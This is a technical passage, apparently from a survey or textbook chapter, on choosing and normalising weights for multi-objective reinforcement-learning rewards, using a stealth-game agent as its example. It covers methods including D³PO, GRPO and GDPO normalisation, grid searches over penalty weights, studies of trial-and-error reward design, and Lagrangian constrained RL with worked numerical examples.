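### Opposing signals

An action that helps one objective often harms another. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the resulting updates can cancel in the parts of a neural network that both objectives share. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* measured these conflicts on simulated robots and other standard tasks. Updates for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps on the robot tasks, and adding the advantages before computing the update removed up to 65% of the advantages' total size.

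Some of this cancellation is correct. Suppose a dash across the yard has an advantage of +1 for progress and −0.9 for stealth, and each term has a weight of one half. The weighted advantage is +0.05. If those weights match the designer's preferences, the designer is nearly indifferent to the dash, so the learning signal should be small.

The paper's method, D³PO, modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO reuses each batch for several updates and uses clipping to limit how far an action's probability can move. With the paper's setting, once the probability of a well-rewarded action has risen by more than 20%, PPO stops pushing it up. If the advantage is negative, PPO still pushes the probability back down. Ordinary PPO clips the weighted sum, whereas D³PO clips each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards.

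The two orders give identical updates until clipping takes effect. Suppose other updates have already raised the probability of the dash by more than 20%. Ordinary PPO clips the weighted advantage of +0.05 and makes no further change. D³PO clips the progress term but keeps the stealth term, 0.5 × −0.9 = −0.45, so the probability falls. The paper describes this as saving a valid signal that ordinary PPO discards. In this example, though, it mainly holds back an action that the weighted sum still slightly favours.

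The brake seems to help. The paper compared three versions over 1.5 million steps, with five random seeds each. The scores below are hypervolumes in units of 100,000.

| Simulated robot | Weight and add, then clip | Normalise, weight and add, then clip | Clip each objective, then weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

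The humanoid has to trade forward speed against energy use. Its weighted return, averaged over many choices of weights, rose from 287 in the first version to 511 in the third. Both figures measure the same weighted sum, so the first version had clearly missed policies that the weights favoured. The gains on the hopper are small enough to be noise.

Applying the weights after clipping instead of before changes the path training takes but not the optimum, because every round of updates starts with nothing clipped, and both orders then push the policy in the same direction. Two other parts of D³PO can move the optimum. One is a term that makes the policies for different weights behave differently, and without it the humanoid's hypervolume fell to 2.32. The other is the normalisation of each objective's advantages, which D³PO uses according to the description of the method, although a later definition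 uses unnormalised advantages.

### Normalising the sum or each term

Suppose one attempt earns 1 for progress and 0 for stealth, and another earns 0 for progress and 1 for stealth. With equal weights, both totals are 1. After GRPO subtracts the average, both attempts have an advantage of 0, and the agent learns nothing from the difference between them.

If the algorithm normalises each term first, the advantages for progress are +0.71 and −0.71 and those for stealth are −0.71 and +0.71. With equal weights, they still add up to zero. The two methods differ only when the weights do:

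| Weights (progress, stealth) | Advantages after normalising the sum | Advantages after normalising each term |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1.1, 1 | +0.71 and −0.71 | +0.07 and −0.07 |
| 2, 1 | +0.71 and −0.71 | +0.71 and −0.71 |
| 5, 1 | +0.71 and −0.71 | +2.83 and −2.83 |

Normalising the summed reward preserves which attempt is better but not by how much. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that normalises each term within the group, then rescales the result across the whole batch. They say it gives non-zero advantages for three attempts that earn (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is true of each term separately, but with equal weights the terms cancel, so the combined advantages are still zero.

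*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that normalising the summed reward gives any two attempts in a group the same training signal if their weighted totals are equal, while normalising each term separately generally does not. The paper treats the identical signal as a loss of information. But if the weights express what the designer wants, attempts with equal totals are equally good, and training has no reason to favour one over the other.

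Normalising each term also changes what the weights mean. If the two attempts had earned (10, 0) and (0, 1), the first would have a much larger total, yet normalising each term would again give zero for both. Each weight now applies per standard deviation of its term, rather than per step or per detection, and that standard deviation depends on what the agent is currently doing.

Suppose the agent in the yard chooses only between the open route and the tunnel, and the algorithm normalises steps and detections separately over large groups. If the agent takes each route half the time, the standard deviation is 7 for steps and 0.47 for detections. With equal weights, one detection counts as much as 7/0.47, or about 15 steps. If the agent takes the open route 90% of the time, the standard deviations are 4.2 and 0.50, and one detection counts as much as only about 8 steps, although the designer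 has not changed the weights.

The outcome can then depend on where training starts. The tunnel is the better route when one detection counts as much as more than 25.5 steps. When the stealth weight is 1.9 times the progress weight, a detection counts as much as 28 steps for an agent that starts by taking each route half the time, so the agent shifts towards the tunnel until it takes it on about 91% of runs. For an agent that starts by taking the open route 90% of the time, a detection counts as much as only 16 steps, and the agent ends up always taking the open route.

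*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a paper on training a medical language model, reports that such shifts are fastest early in training and make the updates oscillate. Its remedy is to measure the averages and standard deviations once, before training, and keep them fixed. The normalisation then amounts to a fixed choice of units, so each weight keeps the same meaning throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed scales, which prevented the collapse in their Japanese translations almost as well as MO-GRPO did, but they warn that the right scales differ between datasets.

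Dividing each reward term by its standard deviation causes a further problem when a term stops improving. Once nearly all attempts score the same on that term, its standard deviation is close to zero, and the division magnifies whatever trivial differences remain. *SAW* (2026) found that when a model learned to use software tools under equal weights, the reward for correct calls levelled off early while the reward for correct format was still changing.

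Despite these problems, normalising each term can work well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use tools, five times with each method. On average, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of answers correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GDPO was better on both measures, so GRPO had missed an outcome that any positive weights on those measures would favour. GDPO therefore improved the training path here, even though it can move the optimum in general. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy barely changed but no answers had the correct format. The division probably helped in groups where all attempts were equally correct, because it turned small differences in format into a full-sized signal.

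*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of rewards and changes only the number that divides it. In ordinary GRPO, a reward with large values can determine almost all of that divisor. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total's variance. CorrGRPO's divisor depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, not on their scales. It is the same for every attempt in a group, so the weights keep their meaning within the group. On 228 programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% after training with CorrGRPO, 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. However, only 80.7% of its programs ran without errors after CorrGRPO, compared with 85.5% after GRPO.

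Even a shared divisor can change the optimum when training covers many problems. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that GRPO's division changes only the size of the expected update on a single problem with a pass-or-fail reward. Across several problems, the division makes some count for more than others, which can change the direction of the combined update. A stealth agent trained on several maps could therefore favour maps other than those that matter most for its average return.

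### Easy rewards and weak weights

None of these normalisations stops an agent from learning the easy objective first. Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding them separately for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO. On a set of competition problems called AIME, the model's accuracy was 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

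Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. They attribute the weak effect to the difference in difficulty between the two objectives. Part of the explanation may be simpler, because changing a weight also has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, as in the yard.

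Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this condition, lowering the weight relaxed the length limit steadily. The condition changes the optimum, because a short wrong answer no longer earns anything. In a stealth game, the designer could similarly reward staying in cover only on runs that reach the goal, so that an agent that hides forever earns nothing. An agent that has never reached the goal would then receive neither reward, and would still need some other help to get there.

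## What experiments on choosing weights found

In *Evolution of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning applied to Stealth Games*, Mendonça (2016) trained agents on one simulated game with four rewards, two written by hand and two found by automatic search. The character has to cross a square map 500 units wide, with randomly placed walls and up to four patrols. Each patrol walks the shortest path between two random points and sees 120 units ahead unless a wall blocks its view. A run succeeds if the character reaches its destination and fails if a patrol sees it first.

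### A stealth game with hand-written rewards

A conventional path planner handles the walking. It favours routes with cover, avoids patrols and recalculates the path every 0.07 seconds. A character that only follows the planner succeeds in 95.0% of games against one patrol and 67.5% against four. The learning agent decides when to follow the planner, hide, pursue the nearest patrol or eliminate it with a silenced weapon. A shot always hits within 60 units and hits half the time between 60 and 100. A miss alerts every patrol.

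The agent's state records how many patrols are nearby and at what distances (eight possible values), how close any approaching patrols are (four values), and whether the nearest patrol is visible, whether it is within 60 units and whether it is moving (two values each). That makes 8 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 states. With four actions in each state, the agent has 1,024 values to learn, one for each pair of state and action.

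The plain reward, +1 for arriving and −1 for detection, was enough on one fixed map where the patrols repeated the same movements. Q-learning settled on a winning sequence after 35 games, and Sarsa(λ) after two. But when the simulator generated a new map with four patrols for every game, none of the three algorithms in the study found a good policy. Mendonça points out that a successful run may contain several bad decisions, which the +1 reinforces along with the good ones.

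The two tests also used different discount factors, 0.9 on the fixed map and 0.1 on the random ones. With a factor of 0.1, a reward of 1 that arrives five decisions later is worth 0.00001, so reaching the destination teaches the agent almost nothing about any decision before the last one or two. Mendonça does not report results for the plain reward on random maps with a higher factor, so the discounting may explain the failure as well as the reward does.

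The second reward keeps the +1 and −1 and adds small bonuses for following an expert's rules. The agent should eliminate a patrol within 60 units, walk on if no patrol is within 170 units, hide if a patrol is fairly near and is approaching or standing still, pursue a lone patrol that is walking away, and otherwise walk on. The agent earns 0.07 for following whichever rule applies and loses 0.04 for breaking any rule except the last. With this reward, all three algorithms reached about 80% success against four patrols after roughly 200 training games.

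These rewards are close to direct instructions. At a discount factor of 0.1, a detection one decision later reduces the agent's return by 0.1, while following a rule instead of breaking it adds 0.11. Leaving later rewards aside, following the rule is slightly better even if a patrol is then certain to see the agent at the next decision. Mendonça observes that the agents end up obeying the rules whichever algorithm trains them, so the 80% mostly measures how good the rules are.

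Raising the discount factor lowered the agent's success rate from 80.6% at 0.1 to 77.7% at 0.5 and 73.1% at 0.9. Mendonça attributes this to bad hiding places. Sometimes the agent hides as the rule requires, but a patrol still finds it and it receives the −1 penalty. At a factor of 0.9, a detection at the next decision carries a discounted penalty of 0.9, about eight times the value of following the rule, so such failures can make the agent abandon the expert's strategy.

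It is odd, though, that patrols caught the agent more often when detection counted for more. If hiding is better than the alternatives, accurate estimates would rank it highest at any discount factor. The fixed learning rate of 0.1 may be part of the reason. Each failure moved the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the bad outcome, so a few failures in a row could lead the agent to avoid hiding. The rewards given by the rules may also have changed which policy was best. An agent that collected 0.07 at every decision forever would earn a discounted total of 0.7 at a factor of 0.9, but only 0.08 at a factor of 0.1, so a higher factor makes staying where a rule gives rewards more competitive with moving on.

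The training games mattered more than the discount factor. A Q-learning agent trained against one patrol succeeded in 59.4% of games against four, worse than the path planner alone. With the same reward, an agent trained against four patrols succeeded in 80.1%.

None of these rewards includes a penalty for time. But Mendonça varied the balance between distance and exposure in an older path planner, the Dark Path Algorithm, which adds a visibility score to the distance. With a visibility weight of 0, the planner ignored cover, and with 0.0001, distance still mattered more. Weights of 1 and 10 produced nearly the same path, which kept to cover, just as the tunnel is chosen at all large weights in the three-route example.

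### Two evolutionary searches

Mendonça then used genetic algorithms to look for a reward without an expert's help. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, then combines and randomly alters the better ones to produce the next generation. One search evolved all 1,024 numbers in the reward table. The other evolved lists of up to 20 rules, such as "if the nearest patrol is standing still, eliminate it". Each rule gives a reward of 1 for the named action and −0.05 for any other. Neither search included the +1 for arriving or the −1 for detection in the reward.

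The program scored each candidate reward by running 100 games with a Q-learning agent that was still learning from it, and counting the successes. The games were the same for every candidate and deliberately hard, so a reward scored well only if the agent learned the right behaviour from it quickly. The table gives the results of later tests on 1,000 random games with four patrols.

| Method | Success | Behaviour |
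|---|---|---|
| Path planner alone | 67.5% | Always walks on |
| Evolved table | 69.1% | Mostly walks on, but tends to pursue patrols and eliminate them when near |
| Evolved rules | 76.5% | Hides well and rarely eliminates a patrol |
| Expert's rules | 80.1% | Hides from approaching patrols, and follows and eliminates those that walk away |

Mendonça gives these figures a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but that margin applies to an average over 50 tests of 1,000 games each. Single tests had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, which implies a margin of about 2.6 points. With that wider margin, the evolved table is hard to distinguish from the path planner, and the expert's lead of 3.6 points over the evolved rules is borderline.

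The best evolved list has seven rules, and later rules override earlier ones. Together, they reward the agent for walking on when no patrol is approaching. When one is approaching, they reward hiding if the nearest patrol is out of sight or more than 60 units away. If the nearest patrol is within 60 units and in view, they reward eliminating it if it is standing still, and walking on otherwise. No rule rewards pursuit. Two of the seven rules have no effect because later rules always override them.

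This agent evades most patrols, while the expert's agent stalks and shoots them. The success rate doesn't distinguish between evading a patrol and killing it, so a designer who compared the agents by that measure alone would choose the more violent one.

Mendonça, Bernardino and Fonseca Neto later reported the opposite ranking in *Reinforcement learning with optimized reward function for stealth applications* (2018), with the evolved reward ahead of the hand-made one. The abstract gives no figures and does not explain the reversal. The searches in the thesis ran for only 20 to 30 generations, and Mendonça thought that more might raise the scores. The thesis also suggests adding the +1 and −1 to the evolved rules, so that the agent can depart from them when they fail. Either change might have closed the thesis's 3.6-point gap and reversed the ranking.

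### Grid searches over penalty weights

A simpler way to choose weights is to try every combination from a fixed list. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a game character that had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements. The requirements were to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The character received a reward for progress and arrival, minus a penalty whenever it broke a requirement. For each penalty, the researchers tried seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

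| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did well on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking, and all seven weights produced an agent that looked at it often enough. Avoiding lava interferes much more. With both penalties, most agents either broke a requirement or were poor at reaching the goal. The two good runs used marker and lava weights of 0.10 and 2.0, and of 0.25 and 1.0. Every run lasted 3 million steps, so the largest search used about a billion steps, and it found no suitable weights.

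Roy and colleagues later trained an agent that reached the goal and met all three requirements plus two more, using a method that adjusts the weights during training. This shows the behaviour was possible, so either the grid missed the right weights or it included some and training with them failed.

A grid of weights can easily miss a narrow range that works. Seven values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 increase by a factor of about 2.15 at each step. In the original three-route example, the hedge is best only for weights between 24 and 26.67, which differ by a factor of 1.11. If a designer places the grid without knowing where this range lies, the chance that one of the seven values falls inside it is about 14%. If three requirements each had an independent range this narrow, the chance that any of the 343 combinations fell inside all three would be about 1 in 390.

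The grid may also have started too high. The smallest marker weight, 0.1, was already enough to make the agent look at the marker, and one of the two good runs used that weight. Roy and colleagues trained no agents with weights below 0.1, so they may have missed good combinations there.

There are also signs of trouble in training. The grids show one agent per combination, so an unlucky run looks the same as a bad weight. The method with adjustable weights also failed at first. Its agent met all five requirements at once but never solved the main task until the researchers added another requirement, to reach the goal. That agent trained for up to 10 million steps, over three times as many as the agents in the grids.

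A designer could separate the two explanations further without training more agents. The designer would record each agent's discounted progress reward and its discounted count of each violation, then calculate its score under every combination of weights. If an agent trained under other weights scores higher than agent B under B's own weights, training failed for B. Roy and colleagues do not report this check. The check can't prove that training succeeded, because all 343 agents may have missed the same better policy.

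A reward with only a stealth term and a progress term has one ratio to search, and fifty runs may be feasible. But published stealth rewards usually have more terms. HAVEN's reward has four unpublished weights, not counting its bonuses. Four weights leave three ratios, so testing every combination of seven values per ratio would again take 343 runs.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Most designers adjust a reward by hand while watching one algorithm learn from it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then tested whether a reward that works well with one algorithm or set of training settings also works well with another.

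Booth and colleagues used a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They removed some rewards that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196. They then trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward in each setting and ranked the rewards by the total number of steps without hunger during training.

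| Change between the two rankings | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C (two learning algorithms) | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. At 0.07, ignoring ties, two settings agree on which of two rewards is better only about 53 or 54 times in 100. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, this reward produced around 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and around 13,000 at 0.99.

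Changing the discount factor can alter which policy is best, as it does in the guarded yard, so those rows mix this effect with differences in training. Neither the learning rate nor the choice of algorithm can alter the best policy if the discount factor stays the same. The low correlations in the last three rows therefore point to differences in training. The 107 rewards in those three rows came from people, and all had the right optimal policy at least when food and water were in adjacent corners.

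Noise probably also lowers the correlations, since each score averages only ten agents. In the first trials with one hand-written reward, the DDQN algorithm scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. The gap was still large, but much smaller than the one that had led them to pick out this reward.

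The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of their final rewards, 83% had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% still did when they were in opposite corners. Whether many of these rewards gave the right policy depended on the distances in the map, just as the same weight can select the hedge in one yard and the open ground in a larger one.

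Most participants ranked the four states from best to worst and turned the ranking into numbers, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Giving a stealth agent a cover bonus that makes it loiter is the same mistake.

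Booth and colleagues also judged that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. They retrained agents on the rewards each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. A participant counted as overfitting if a discarded reward did much better than the final one with any of the three. This test leaves out the algorithm the participant had chosen, so some of the 15 may simply have picked a poor reward. The study used only one kind of task.

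Comparisons between algorithms are harder to interpret if rewards suit particular algorithms. In *An Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning & Neuroevolution in Stealth Game Problems*, Silva (2024) tuned and compared learning algorithms on several stealth levels. Rainbow-DQN did best among the reinforcement-learning methods, and a genetic algorithm did best among those that evolve neural networks. These results compare algorithms, not weights, but the gridworld experiments suggest that a different reward could have changed the ranking.

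Readers often cannot check such things because papers omit the settings. Knox and colleagues examined ten driving papers and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time step length.

### What an automatic search optimises

A search needs a score for comparing rewards, and the score has its own balance between speed and stealth. In Mendonça's game a slow success counts as much as a quick one, so the search gives time no weight, except that a candidate reward has to teach the agent quickly. In the original three-route example, the route with the highest success rate depends on how the designer defines success:

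| Definition of success | Open | Hedge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives undetected | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Arrives undetected within 20 steps | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Arrives undetected within 12 steps | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Here the time limit affects behaviour as a weight would. A designer who stops episodes after 20 steps to save computing time has in effect chosen the hedge, perhaps without considering how many steps a detection is worth.

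The search may also be unable to produce the behaviour that scores highest. The modified hedge route, with a 0.37 chance of detection, has a success rate within 20 steps of 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the open route. But if the search varies only the weights on steps and detection, its agents take either the open route or the tunnel, and the open route is the better of the two. To produce agents that take the hedge route, the search would also have to change the form of the reward, for example by penalising each step after the sixteenth more heavily.

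Language models can easily change the form of a reward because they write it as program code. In the Eureka system, a language model drafts a reward from a task description and revises it based on the trained agent's performance. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that Eureka relies on coarse feedback such as success rate, which reveals little about how the agent behaves. In the game with patrols, that feedback would not distinguish an agent that hides from one that shoots.

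Lee and colleagues built a system that aims for behaviour that matches the instructions, and used a vision-language model based on GPT-4.1 to judge the match. They tested it on 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms and four whole-body tasks for simulated humanoids. The agents followed the instructions closely, but on some tasks they succeeded less often than Eureka's. Telling a stealth agent to arrive quickly and unseen doesn't specify how much speed it should give up for stealth. If a model judges the result, that trade-off comes from the model, and the designer may never learn what it is. The same concern applies to Cardenoso (2025), whose method generates rewards without a measure of success defined in advance by a person.

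A designer can instead state preferences between examples of behaviour and check whether a reward matches them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of this match. In the yard, no weight makes the reward match the preferences of a designer who prefers the modified hedge to both other routes, and such a check can show this before any training. The paper warns that the measure is unreliable if the stated preferences differ from the person's real ones.

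The choice of test maps also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new environments for testing a driving reward. In simulations where the researchers knew the correct reward, this method recovered better rewards than picking environments at random or by how hard they looked. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the designer's reward made the car crash. Similarly, a quiet level with one tempting short cut may test a stealth reward better than a level full of guards.

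## Setting a limit on detection in place of a weight

Instead of pricing a detection in steps, a designer can state how often detection is acceptable. The agent should reach the goal as quickly as possible, provided that guards detect it on at most 40% of runs. This is a constrained problem, in which the agent does as well as it can on one objective while keeping another within a stated limit. For the guarded yard it reads

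minimise average steps, subject to chance of detection ≤ d

with d = 0.40.

Such a limit is easier to state than a weight because the designer can check it by counting detections over a thousand test runs, while no count can show whether a detection is worth 25 steps. The limit also still works after some changes to the map. When every route in the yard doubled in length, the agent with a weight of 25 crossed the open ground, but a 40% limit still rules out that route if its chance of detection stays at 0.60.

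Taken literally, though, a limit implies odd preferences. If the limit on the chance of detection is 0.40, the agent must not accept 0.41 however much time that would save, and it has no reason to go below 0.40 even if one extra step would bring the chance down to 0.10.

### From a limit to a moving weight

Standard algorithms maximise a single number, so the usual method turns the limit back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian:

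L = average steps + λ × (chance of detection − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent chooses a policy to minimise L, while λ is set to maximise it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ increases L without bound. If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is largest at λ = 0, which leaves only the steps. A policy that minimises this maximum value of L therefore solves the constrained problem.

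For any fixed λ, the part λ × d is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. What remains is steps + λ × chance of detection, the same cost as before with λ in place of w, so an ordinary algorithm can train the agent. The slope of L with respect to λ is the chance of detection minus d, which gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured detection rate − d))

where η is a step size. With η = 10, a detection rate of 55% raises the weight by 1.5 and a rate of 30% lowers it by 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the same kind of update to agents that see only part of the state, as most stealth agents do.

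Here too, the cost must count only the first detection and must not be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 60% chance of detection at step 50 counts as only 0.36, which is within the 40% limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) likewise point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average.

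### The yard with a 40% limit

In the modified yard, where no weight selects the hedge, these are the candidates under a limit of 0.40:

| Policy | Average steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 0.60 |
| Hedge | 16 | 0.37 |
| Tunnel | 24 | 0.05 |
| Hedge on 87% of runs, open on the rest | 15.2 | 0.40 |
| Tunnel on 36.4% of runs, open on the rest | 15.1 | 0.40 |

An agent that must commit to one route should take the hedge, the quicker of the two routes within the limit. If the agent may choose its route at random, the best policy takes the tunnel with probability 0.20/0.55 = 0.364. This lowers the chance of detection from 0.60 to exactly 0.40 and takes 15.1 steps on average.

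The multiplier moves toward 14/0.55, or about 25.45, where the open route and the tunnel score equally. Below that value the agent takes the open route and exceeds the detection limit, so the multiplier rises; above it the agent takes the tunnel and stays under the limit, so the multiplier falls. Suppose the agent retrains fully after each update, with η = 1 and exact measurements. The multiplier then rises by 0.20 after an update on the open route and falls by 0.35 after one on the tunnel. It soon enters a repeating cycle between 25.15 and 25.65, with seven updates on the open route and four on the tunnel.

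Four updates in eleven is 36.4%, the share of tunnel runs in the best randomised policy, so the agent behaves optimally when averaged over training. But at any moment it follows either a route that guards detect 60% of the time or one that takes 24 steps, and it never takes the hedge. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one of those two routes.

The multiplier still helps the designer judge whether the limit is worth the lost speed. At a multiplier of 25.45, tightening the limit by one percentage point slows a randomising agent by about a quarter of a step.

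### A task that no weights specify

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a small task in which the problem is starker. An agent moves between a base and two regions, A and B. From the base it must go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The agent can solve the task by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available moves, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

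Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ in A and λ₂ in B. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the base every other step, which is as often as it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best by staying in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the desired policy is optimal, but so is staying in A forever. No linear combination of the rewards makes the desired policy the only optimal one.

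A deterministic agent could also solve the task by repeating the sequence base, A, A, base, B, B, but it would have to remember whether it has just arrived in A or has already stayed there for a step. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply this memory by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent meets many values of the multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. After training, the multipliers keep changing by the update rule. While the agent is away from A, the multiplier for A rises until the agent goes there and stays long enough to bring it down.

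Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent run this way meets every requirement in the long-run average with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the gap between any single reward and its target, so a smaller step size η gives a tighter guarantee. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement and that training has found the best behaviour for each set of multipliers. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

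In the yard, such an agent would take the open ground on seven of every eleven crossings and the tunnel on the other four. It would meet the limit over many crossings without using the hedge. The designer could change the limit without retraining, because d appears only in the multiplier update. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) uses this property with many agents, which train independently and can then handle any limit.

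Yu and colleagues instead replace the changing multiplier with a fixed reward function. They study problems that continue without resets, where the aim is a high average reward per step. Their agent's state includes z, the total violation so far, and each step's reward is reduced by the increase in a penalty score Φ(z). The score is zero while the agent is within its limit overall, then rises slowly at first and linearly after that. Over the whole run, these reductions cancel except for the final score, as in potential-based shaping, but here the final score is meant to change the best policy.

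With this method, both the shortfall in reward and the total violation grow roughly as √T over T steps, compared with T^(2/3) for the best previous efficient algorithms with comparable guarantees. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, those rates give 1,000 and 10,000. The result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It also measures violation as a net total, so a long stretch below the detection limit can offset a later stretch above it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues restrict this offsetting by never letting a multiplier fall below zero.

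### A single policy that meets the limit

Other researchers want a final policy that the designer can use on its own. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees cover only a mixture of all the policies produced during training. A designer would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each use, and that policy might badly violate the limit.

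Lu, Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, and the second earns 1 towards a requirement that must average at least 0.7. The best policy picks the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. A standard method that alternates between policy and multiplier updates swung back and forth, much like the agent in the yard. Their method settled on the right mixture. It adds an entropy bonus, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy, and damps the multiplier.

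The same bonus works well in the modified yard, where it gives the designer a single policy that is almost as fast as the best mixture. With a weight of one step on the bonus, the multiplier settles at about 24.25. The agent then averages 15.14 steps, against 15.09 for the best mixture, and guards detect it on 40% of runs. It still takes the open route on 46% of runs, with the hedge on 30% and the tunnel on 24%.

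Lu, Lin and colleagues prove that the number of updates their method needs grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 11. They tested the method on gridworlds with 21 and 25 states, which are far smaller than a game level.

### Several limits at once

Roy and colleagues, who searched 343 combinations of penalty weights without finding a good agent, used limits to train game characters with up to five requirements. Each requirement has an indicator cost, which is 1 at steps where a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so the designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing the scale of the reward. When costs are harder to interpret, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what range of limits makes sense.

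For stealth, the designer should limit detections per run or the number of exposed steps, rather than the share of steps that are exposed, because an agent can lower that share by waiting out of sight.

Roy and colleagues also normalised the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task add up to 1. To test this, they required a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced that requirement with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with normalisation. Without it, the multiplier kept growing, the character's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed.

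A drawback of normalising is that the weight on the main task approaches 0 as the weight on a broken requirement approaches 1. This helps explain why the characters with five requirements neglected the goal at first. The extra requirement that got them moving was a success constraint, under which a character must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. When a character falls short of that rate, the multiplier on this constraint rises and pushes it to move, even if it breaks other requirements for a while.

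A character rarely reaches the goal early in training, so the success constraint alone gives little guidance. In the best version, the constraint's multiplier also serves as the weight on the ordinary progress reward whenever it exceeds that reward's own weight. Characters trained this way improved much faster on the main task. The method also worked on a larger map with buildings and uneven terrain, where a character met four requirements after up to 50 million steps.

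In a stealth game, the designer has to check that a success constraint and a detection limit are compatible. If detection ends the run, an agent in the modified yard cannot meet a requirement to reach the goal on 99% of runs, because even the tunnel has a 5% chance of detection.

### Averages, bad tails and single runs

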